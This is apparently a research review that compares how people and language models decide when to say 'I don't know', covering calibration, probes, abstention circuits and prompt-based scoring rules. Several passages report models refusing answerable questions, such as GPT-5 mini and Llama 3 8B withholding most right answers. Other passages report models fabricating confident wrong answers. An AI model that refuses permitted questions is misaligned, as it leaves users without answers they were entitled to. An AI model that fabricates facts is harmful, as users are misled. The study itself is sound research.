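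Giving coarser answers helps people stay accurate as their memories fade. In a 2005 experiment that Goldsmith and colleagues describe, people read a transcript of a mock witness statement and answered questions about it. After 24 hours, they gave coarser answers than people tested immediately and were just as accurate. After a week, accuracy fell even though the answers were coarser still, partly because people were not allowed to say "don't know". In a later experiment, people could either give coarser answers or say "don't know", and accuracy held steady over 48 hours, although they gave fewer and coarser answers.

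Evans and Fisher (2010) compared three ways of questioning people about a video of a mock crime, ten minutes or a week after they watched it. Accuracy was 94% when people told the story in their own words and 84% when they answered specific or yes/no questions. Accuracy was only about three points lower after a week, because people reported less and were less precise. They said "don't know" more often to yes/no questions than to specific ones, possibly because they could not give a vaguer answer.

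### When a vague answer would sound absurd

Under this rule, someone who knows almost nothing about Africa should say something like "between 5 and 200" when asked how many countries it has. People rarely talk like this. In an experiment by Yaniv and Foster, people gave ranges that were supposed to contain the right answer 95% of the time but contained it only 47% of the time. They may have been overconfident, or they may have avoided ranges so wide that others would laugh at them.

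Ackerman and Goldsmith propose that an answer must be both likely enough to be right and precise enough to be worth giving. When people know little, there may be no answer that is both. Ackerman and Goldsmith predicted that people would then often give a reasonably precise answer that they doubt, because a ridiculously vague answer is embarrassing immediately, while an error may come to light much later or never.

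The researchers gave 24 students 20 very hard questions and 20 moderately hard ones, all with numerical answers. The students could answer with a number or a range of any width, and were asked to be as helpful as they could to a friend. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

Students got 37% of their answers right on the very hard questions and 63% on the others, although they could have made their ranges wide enough to be equally accurate on both sets. They were partly aware of the difference, since their average confidence was 60% on the very hard questions and 71% on the others. Ackerman and Goldsmith estimated that students usually wanted to be about 70% sure of an answer, but that their confidence was below their own criterion when they answered 45% of the very hard questions and 27% of the others.

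A second experiment ruled out other features of the hard questions as the cause. Students first read short texts that contained the answers to half of a set of very hard questions. They later gave answers below their criterion to 25% of the questions the texts had covered, compared with 45% of the rest.

Another 24 students then answered the original questions, this time with the option to say "don't know". They used it for 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the others. Answers below the criterion fell from about 36% of all questions to 17% of the answers given, as Ackerman and Goldsmith had predicted.

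However, the option hardly improved accuracy. The table compares the two groups. Its quantity and withholding figures are calculated from the published averages. An answer counts as right if its range contains the true value.

| | Very hard: had to answer | Very hard: could say "don't know" | Moderately hard: had to answer | Moderately hard: could say "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in answers given | 60% | 69% | 71% | 79% |
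| Accuracy | 37% | 39% | 63% | 65% |
| Quantity | 37% | 21% | 63% | 46% |
| Wrong answers withheld | – | 47% | – | 34% |
| Right answers withheld | – | 42% | – | 28% |
| Withholding ratio | – | 1.1 | – | 1.2 |

These ratios are close to 1, the value expected if people withheld answers indiscriminately, and far below the ratio of 4 or more that the students Koriat and Goldsmith tested achieved on ordinary questions they answered in their own words. This may be because people who can choose a range have already widened the answers they doubt, so their remaining differences in confidence may predict less well which answers are right.

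The groups compared were small and made up of different students, although their knowledge was similar. Students who could say "don't know" may also have given narrower ranges, which would make their answers more useful without raising accuracy. Still, the result suggests that a "don't know" option can lose many partly informative answers when people are also free to give vague answers.

An interviewer may be able to prevent some of this by explaining how precise an answer needs to be. Whether an answer is too vague depends on the question and the listener. Israeli judges in Ackerman and Goldsmith's study accepted a 30-year range for Franklin Roosevelt's first election as US president, but not for the year David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, immigrated. A witness who thinks only an exact time will do might offer "late afternoon" if the interviewer says a rough time would help.

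### Partial answers from language models

Language models can also hedge, give a coarser answer or explain why they can't answer. Wen and colleagues place abstention on a scale from 0 (a full answer) to 1 (no answer), with replies such as "I can't answer that, but it might be Tuesday" in between. In their scheme, the degree of abstention depends on whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is, and whether answering would conflict with human values. Some existing systems use a threshold to turn these partial replies into either answers or refusals. This loses the same kind of information as counting every "don't know" from a witness as silence.

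A model that states its confidence lets the user decide what to believe. With a criterion of 0.5, the simulated person described earlier withheld half of all answers, and a quarter of the withheld answers were right. A model that states its confidence could instead give these answers and label them as doubtful. Users would then receive 12.5 more right answers per 100 questions, along with 37.5 more wrong ones. This helps a user who can check the answers but may harm one who ignores the label.

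The label must also match the model's real chance of being right. Wen and colleagues describe a 2022 method in which a separate program estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, and the model adjusts the confidence of its wording. A 2024 method called LACIE uses a game between a speaker and a listener to create training examples of well-judged confidence. Models trained on these examples also began to abstain, so training a model to hedge may also make it withhold some answers it would otherwise have given.

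An abstention can be more useful if the model gives a reason for it. If the model lacks the knowledge, the user can look elsewhere. If the question rests on a false assumption, the user needs a correction, and if a document doesn't contain enough information, the user can supply another. Low confidence alone does not distinguish these cases. Wen and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from a model's confidence whether a question is answerable. Similarly, a witness can doubt a particular answer without believing that there was nothing to see.

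Models can also treat a passage on the right subject as if it contained the answer. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) studied models that answer questions from passages found by a search system. Models trained to recognise useless passages by pairing questions with random text did much worse when a passage was closely related to the question but did not contain the answer. They may have learned to detect a change of subject instead of a missing answer. Such a model would give the wrong reason for abstaining, or not abstain at all, in the cases where users most need the warning.

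A coarser answer can preserve true information only when the model has some partial knowledge. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but none of DeepSeek-V3's three guesses fell in that season, so there is no sign that it knew enough to answer "autumn". If a model half knew a date, its repeated guesses might cluster around the right time of year, and a coarser answer would preserve that information.

A tester could find out whether partial answers lose less correct information than plain abstention by giving a model the same questions under forced report, with a "don't know" option, and with freedom to hedge or answer vaguely. The tester would need to score precise and coarse answers separately, and count a hedged answer as wrong if it is false. Otherwise a model could appear to keep more true answers by attaching a "perhaps" to every guess.

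## Whether language models can tell what they know

Allowing a model to say "I don't know" improves its answers only if something inside the model differs between right answers and wrong ones. As with people, either monitoring can fail because the model has no usable signal of its own errors, or control can fail because the signal has little effect on whether the model answers.

### Four ways to measure confidence

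| Signal | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | How strongly the model predicts the words it gives | Almost nothing, but the tester needs access to the probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | How often repeated attempts give the same answer | Many runs per question, and a way to group answers that mean the same |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is | A few extra words, or one extra request |
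| Probe | Patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany right answers | Access to that activity, and marked answers to train on |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether an answer is correct, using the numbers the model computes while processing a question.

The probability a model gives to an answer depends on the phrasing as well as on the fact. A model that always names Paris may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Multiple-choice questions avoid this, because one letter is the whole answer. Most commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out, so outside testers often have to rely on the confidence a model states. Researchers disagree about which signal is better, probability or stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that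 the result can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a tester asks a model four questions ten times each, with some randomness in its choice of words. The most common answer counts as the model's answer, and the share of attempts that gave it counts as its confidence. The numbers are invented:

| Question | Ten attempts | Confidence | Most common answer | With a criterion of 0.6 |
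|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The right answer nine times, a wrong one once | 0.9 | Right | Given |
| B | Ten different wrong dates | 0.1 | Wrong | Withheld |
| C | The right answer four times, two wrong ones three times each | 0.4 | Right | Withheld |
| D | The same false answer ten times | 1.0 | Wrong | Given |

Withholding answers here leaves accuracy at 50% and reduces quantity from 50% to 25%. This happens because any criterion strict enough to remove the false answer to question D also removes the right answer to question A.

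Researchers usually report a model's resolution as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of .5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For questions A, B and C the AUROC is 1, and adding D lowers it to .5.

Repeating a question therefore reveals guesses that vary, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Question D resembles the deceptive questions that Koriat and Goldsmith's students did badly on. If the training text often repeats a misconception, ten attempts at the question are no more independent than the accounts of ten witnesses who read the same false newspaper report.

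A model can make such mistakes and still be well calibrated, because calibration is an average over many questions. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten answers with 90% agreement is false.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of calibration on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, with 50 attempts per question. Nearly all base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did as well as large ones.

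The researchers' explanation is that pretraining improves predictions wherever it easily can. If answers that a model gave in 70% of its attempts were right only 60% of the time, making those answers less probable would improve its predictions, so training should correct the mismatch. But the correction is easy to learn only if the model's internal state indicates, before the first word, which answer is likely to follow. It doesn't when a model works through a mathematics problem step by step. Base models that worked this way were underconfident on school-level problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts disagreed with it.

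### Early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. When the largest model gave an answer more than a 50% probability of being true, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Its probabilities were reasonably calibrated if it first saw some worked examples, but poorly without them.

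They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For each trivia question they collected 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. On new trivia questions the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of .864. Without further training it reached .928 on arithmetic, but only .687 on writing short programs and .606 on completing passages from stories. When the researchers added these tasks to the training, the figures rose to .987, .881 and .853.

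Such a predictor might learn only which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability that had been trained on different texts. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions reflected more than the general difficulty of the questions.

When the researchers replaced the last listed answer with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely and its calibration became worse. This result is directly relevant to "don't know" options because the model's good judgement about which listed answer was best did not carry over to rejecting all of them.

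Two years later, Kapoor and colleagues gave a paper the less hopeful title *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). More recent results also indicate that teaching helps. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), models answered yes or no when asked whether they knew an answer. One model had an AUROC of .601 before training, and all of them reached about .75 after it.

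### Resolution in recent models

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each and asked them to rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compares several OpenAI models on 108 medical questions. The table compares some of these results with those of Koriat and Goldsmith's students, whose gamma correlations can be converted to approximate AUROCs.

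| | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Students | General knowledge, own answers | about .93 |
| Students | General knowledge, list | about .84 |
| Students | Deceptive, own answers | about .63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exam questions, list | .81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Exam questions, list | .77 |
| GPT-5.4 | Exam questions, list | .65 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Exam questions, list | .50 |
| GPT-5 | Medical | .92 |
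| GPT-5 nano | Medical | .64 |

The conversion slightly overstates the students' scores, because gamma ignores pairs of answers with equal confidence and AUROC does not. The students and the models also answered different questions. Still, the best model on the exam questions did nearly as well as students choosing from a list, while the confidence figures from Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, gave no information about whether its answers were correct.

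The strongest models make so few errors that their resolution is hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95% of the exam questions right, leaving about 75 wrong answers across all subjects. Confidence was most informative in applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of .750, and least informative in formal reasoning and natural science, at about .66.

AUROC can also rise without any improvement in monitoring. In two pairs of models, Cacioli looked at questions that the older model had answered wrongly with high confidence. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from .708 to .798. The newer model still got 65% of these questions wrong, but its confidence in those answers was about 8 points lower. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from .565 to .771 because the newer model got 83% of these questions right. It was about as confident as before in its remaining errors.

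The way a tester asks for confidence also affects the results. In a separate test, 20 of the models had to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, although its stated confidence on the exam questions was among the more informative. Across the 20 models, resolution in one test did not predict resolution in the other, so a model that rates its answers well may still choose badly which ones to withdraw.

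### What post-training changes

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The comparison used the probabilities the models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. After post-training, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 6 points to 22. The increase in calibration error ranged from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 points for Gemma 3 4B.

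The type of training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Their theory predicts this, because training a model to imitate examples rewards accurate probabilities, while preference training does not.

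A model can be poorly calibrated after training and still keep its resolution. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment that made all its probabilities less extreme largely fixed this on three tests. Such an adjustment leaves the ranking of answers by confidence almost unchanged, so it could help only because the ranking was still informative.

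Some of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers either as their own or as the user's, and asked for a confidence percentage. The models' confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answers were presented as their own. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, though lower confidence does not by itself separate right answers from wrong ones.

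Models can also lose track of which words were theirs. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six models on word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked immediately who had supplied it, the models always recognised their own words. When asked after a whole block of pairs, and without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, and their confidence no longer predicted whether they were right.

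The experiment tests memory for a conversation, not knowledge of facts, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can tell that it lacks an answer. It is more relevant to long conversations, where a model could treat its own earlier fabrication as something the user had said.

### What probes add

A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains information about whether an answer is correct. It does not show that the model uses this information, or that a reader couldn't get it from the answer itself. For example, long or hesitant answers are more often wrong, and a probe may detect little more than length or hesitancy.

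Several recent experiments compared probes with these simpler clues. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal activity to signals from the output raised AUROC by .002 to .060. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports gains of at most about 3 percentage points over predictions from the prompt. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten features of the answer's text matched or beat probes when models wrote answers in the ordinary way.

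There is some evidence that a model's internal activity reflects more than how hard a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their working through the same layers repeatedly. After controlling for question difficulty, internal activity early in the reasoning added little to predicting correctness across questions. But it could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

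*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also distinguishes a model's decision to answer or abstain from the truth of its answer. The model must compute the decision somewhere, so researchers should be able to find it. The truth of the answer also depends on the world, and the model may not represent it.

### Do models act on their confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used much the same design as Koriat and Goldsmith. GPT-4o first had to answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It was then given the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. The last three rows are calculated from the published figures.

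| | Forced report | Free report |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.7% | 30.0% |
| Wrong | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Abstained | – | 56.6% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 69% |
| Wrong answers withheld | – | 63% |
| Right answers withheld | – | 53% |
| Withholding ratio | – | 1.2 |

GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence had been low on being required to answer. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. Yet the ratio of 1.2 means that the model abstained almost indiscriminately, and it is far below the ratio of about 4 for students who chose from a list.

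Poor monitoring does not seem to be the reason. On other questions from the same test, the probabilities GPT-4o gave to its answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of .90. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, as Higham assumes for people, GPT-4o would have achieved an accuracy of about 94% and a quantity of about 41% by answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence. It actually achieved 69% and 30%. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, its control sensitivity was low. The warning about questions with no correct option may have contributed, since it gave the model a reason to abstain unrelated to its confidence.

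Kumaran and colleagues also found that the confidence the models stated in words helped predict when they abstained, even after taking the probabilities into account, though it was worse than the probabilities at predicting which answers were right.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers directly changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on 25 where it hardly did, then calculated the difference between the two averages. They added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them when pushed hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence.

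This is better evidence than a probe can give, because changing the model's internal activity changed its behaviour. But the pattern came from comparing confidence in an answer with confidence in abstaining, so it may partly represent a readiness to abstain. The change also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When abstention rose from 7% to 66.5%, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose only from 54% to 59%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 50% to 20%.

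The findings apply to models that abstain when given the option. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used three kinds of unanswerable questions: questions nobody can answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which is missing.

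Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other words. A positive difference indicates that the model will answer rather than abstain, and the sign of the difference matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time.

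The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of .811, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The models also abstained on about 32% of the answerable questions, so abstaining too little was not the only problem.

To find the responsible parts, the researchers attached a dial to each of the model's attention heads, which carry information between words, and to the blocks that process each word's position separately. They trained the dials to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the others, once while pushing every dial towards "on" and once towards "off". Most dials ended up where they were pushed. Dials that stayed on in both runs marked parts that promote answering, and dials that stayed off in both marked parts that promote abstaining. These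 parts made up about 5% of the total in a typical model.

The parts of the model that promote answering were more concentrated in its earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, support for answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it did abstain, that support then dropped sharply.

The researchers next strengthened each group of parts, by up to three times:

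| Parts strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Parts that promote answering | 42% | 21% |
| Parts that promote abstaining | 20% | 42% |

Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other by about the same amount, as a shift in the report criterion would. When the answering parts were strengthened much more, the model almost never abstained on answerable questions, but it still answered some unanswerable ones however much the abstaining parts were strengthened.

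Removing parts gave less clear results. Without the abstaining parts, 17% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and 8% switched the other way, while the margin separated the two kinds of question almost as well as before. Removing the answering parts switched 32% of decisions to answering and only 3% to abstaining, although more abstention was expected, and AUROC fell by .17. The answering parts therefore also carry much of the information about which questions have an answer. The two groups have different effects, but they do not control answering and abstaining independently.

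Nguyen and colleagues conclude that abstention fails because the corrective signal, though present, is too weak and comes too late. They tested this with a small classifier that read the activity of the identified parts. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and it abstained on only 13% of the answerable questions. On two collections it had not seen in training, it beat the margin by an average of 7 points.

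These figures suggest that both explanations are partly right. The classifier removed about 40% of the models' wrong decisions, so the models were failing to use information they had. A better classifier might or might not remove the other 60%. The classifier also had an advantage over the models, because the researchers had trained it on questions labeled answerable or unanswerable.

The experiment covers only unanswerable questions. Wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday, may involve a different failure. Signals that work for one kind of question can fail for the other. For example, a measure of agreement among repeated samples separated answerable from unanswerable questions barely better than chance (average AUROC .53).

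### Familiar names

Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on circuits that recognise names and cause fabrication when they misfire. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described one such circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a concept. Some features in this model are active by default and lead it to say that it cannot answer, but a well-known name activates others that suppress them.

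The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but does not know the fact requested. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to switch off the default.

The students tested by Hanczakowski and colleagues were similarly more likely to answer when they recognised cue words in the question, even though recognising the words did not give them the answer. The student experiments measured the size of this effect over many questions. The Anthropic researchers traced individual examples in one model, so their work cannot show how often the misfire happens. If their account is right, models should fabricate more when asked for obscure details about famous people than when asked about people they have no information on.

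## Asking models to abstain through instructions and scoring rules

A user can ask a model to abstain without retraining it, much as an interviewer can instruct a witness without changing what the witness remembers. The user can give the model permission to say "I don't know", warn it against guessing, or tell it how many points a wrong answer loses. How well any of these works depends partly on why models guess.

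### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining creates fabrications and that the usual tests then discourage developers from removing them. A more general result implies the one described at the start, that a pretrained model's fabrication rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training text.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and taken from the training text, and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can sort this pile if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's own error rate when it writes is at least

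2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining keeps small. The factor of 2 arises because each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the pile, but the model generates any falsehood it misclassifies as true with a probability above 1/E.

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers (V/E) is about half a percent. A well-calibrated model that misclassified 20% of birthday statements would therefore get birthdays wrong at least 39% of the time. This holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many examples of "I don't know".

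The proof does not show that fabrication is unavoidable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers that said "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate, but it would be very bad at predicting text, the skill that pretraining rewards. Later training can move a model away from pure prediction.

Most tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply containing some fabrication.

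This shows that the tests favour guessing, but not how much they contribute to fabrication in released models. Developers sometimes accept a lower score. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on 63% of the questions in SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions.

### Putting the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to add a rule to each question in the existing tests. The rule asks the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and explains that an error loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer gains one and "I don't know" scores zero. With this penalty, the best report criterion, by the formula given earlier, is exactly t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper misprints the second as 2.)

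The table shows the average score from answering at three levels of confidence:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two thresholds and abstain under the third. Exam boards have penalized wrong answers for decades, and some researchers have done the same with models, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues compare this to grading students with a penalty they weren't told about.

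In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric". They tested the idea by giving four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without a scoring rule and then with one. They described the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which has the same best criterion for deciding whether to answer as a penalty for errors. The first three columns of figures are calculated from the published scores.

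| Model | Right, no rule | Wrong, no rule | Abstained, no rule | Score with a penalty of 1, unstated | Score with a penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

All four models scored higher when told the scoring rule. GPT-5 gained 13 points, which means that stating the rule removed 13 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained the least, but it also had the most right answers that it could lose by abstaining.

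The researchers also tried to reduce fabrication by having the model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. With no stated rule, this removed about two thirds of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and a third of those made by Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed between 8% and 27% of their correct answers, giving withholding ratios from about 2.6 for Grok 4 to nearly 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

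This method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's usual score from 71 to 61, so a developer who looked only at that score would reject it. With a stated scoring rule, the method helped every model at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, however, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result doesn't measure abstention.

### Were the withheld answers right?

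A rule with no penalty tells the model to make its best guess, so it works as a forced report. Kalai and colleagues ran it on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini as well:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
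| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

Giving GPT-5-mini the option to abstain raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 22% to 43%. It withheld 73% of the answers it would have gotten wrong and 27% of those it would have gotten right, a withholding ratio of 2.7. Only about 9% of the withheld answers would have been right.

The ranking of the two models depends on the instruction. Without a rule, o4-mini leads by 4.6 points on right answers. When both must guess, GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6, so o4-mini's apparent advantage in knowledge came from guessing more often. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini leads by more than 50 points, although either model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

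Claude Opus 4.5 seems to lose more correct answers by abstaining. Its share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. If it then answered every question, about a quarter of its guesses on the questions it had declined were correct.

### Plain permission

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt, which is the closest match to an interviewer's instruction. Their main test was PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions that all have a correct answer, though many are about obscure subjects. The simplest prompt asked only for an answer. A second also told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, and then to give its best guess anyway.

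The best guess allows the same check as in the Dutch medical exam. The table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45% | 52% | 3% | – | – | – |
| | With permission | 23% | 6% | 71% | 88% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 55% | 44% | 0% | – | – | – |
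| | With permission | 48% | 23% | 30% | 47% | 16% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31% | 66% | 4% | – | – | – |
| | With permission | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | 99% | 1.0 |

The same sentence affected three models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made half as many errors and lost a moderate share of its right answers. GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors but also withheld half of the answers it would have gotten right. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, stopped answering almost completely. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of questions, GPT-5 mini withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 76% of its right ones, so its abstentions were close to indiscriminate.

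The prompt invited these models to follow "I don't know" with a guess, so they had less reason than a witness to withhold a doubtful answer altogether. This may have made "I don't know" an easy first reply. But the study's prompts that asked for a confidence rating invited a guess in the same way, and GPT-5 mini and Llama 3 8B abstained less often with those.

### Adding a confidence rating, payoffs and principles

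Zong and colleagues designed their full prompt, I-CALM, around three questions a person might ask before answering: whether they know enough, what happens if they are wrong, and whether they should assert the answer as fact. It asks the model to state its confidence from 0 to 1. It also announces that a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" gains 0.4. Finally, it lists five principles:

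- tell the truth
- treat all topics with respect and humility
- make no assumptions without evidence
- take responsibility for one's words and their consequences
- honour reason, clarity and understanding.

The researchers added these parts in steps. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio |
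|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating and a penalty of 1 for errors | 44% | 41% | 15% | 25% | 4% | 6.9 |
| The same, plus 0.4 points for "I don't know" | 40% | 29% | 31% | 48% | 10% | 4.8 |
| The same, plus the five principles | 36% | 20% | 44% | 64% | 19% | 3.3 |

GPT-5 mini kept far more of its right answers with the full prompt than when it was simply permitted to abstain. Most of this gain came from asking for a confidence rating. Without that request, the model abstained on 75% of questions even with the payoffs and principles in place. Rating an answer may lead the model to use that rating to decide whether to abstain, as Pansky and colleagues suggested for people.

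With the full prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained about as often as with plain permission, but its withholding ratio rose from 2.9 to 4.1. Llama 3 8B answered 45% of the questions instead of almost none, and its withholding ratio was 3.5.

Zong and colleagues also compared the full prompt, which lets the model decide which answers to withhold, with a simpler method. They asked the model for a confidence rating without giving it payoffs or principles, then withheld enough of the lowest-rated answers to match the number of questions answered with the full prompt. They report that the full prompt improved abstention by an average of 28.7% over this method. The gain was 78% for Llama 3 8B and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but GPT-5 mini did 8% worse with the full prompt.

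The third principle, about assumptions without evidence, is the closest the study comes to a warning against guessing. Adding only this principle to the payoffs and confidence rating changed GPT-5 mini's results from 40% right, 29% wrong and 31% abstained to about 36% right, 21% wrong and 43% abstained, almost the same effect as adding all five principles.

The best guesses are less trustworthy in this condition. Only about 6% of the guesses that followed an "I don't know" were right, compared with 20% when the prompt contained all five principles. The instruction not to assume things may have led the model to put less effort into guessing. A poor guess makes it look as if abstaining lost nothing, even if the model could have answered correctly, so a separate test that requires an answer would be a safer check than a guess in the same reply.

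### Caution or better judgement?

*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends keeping the questions fixed and changing only the wording of the incentive, to learn whether a model's ability has improved or only its threshold for answering has changed. Zong and colleagues kept the questions fixed, but their main measure does not fully separate changes in ability from changes in threshold.

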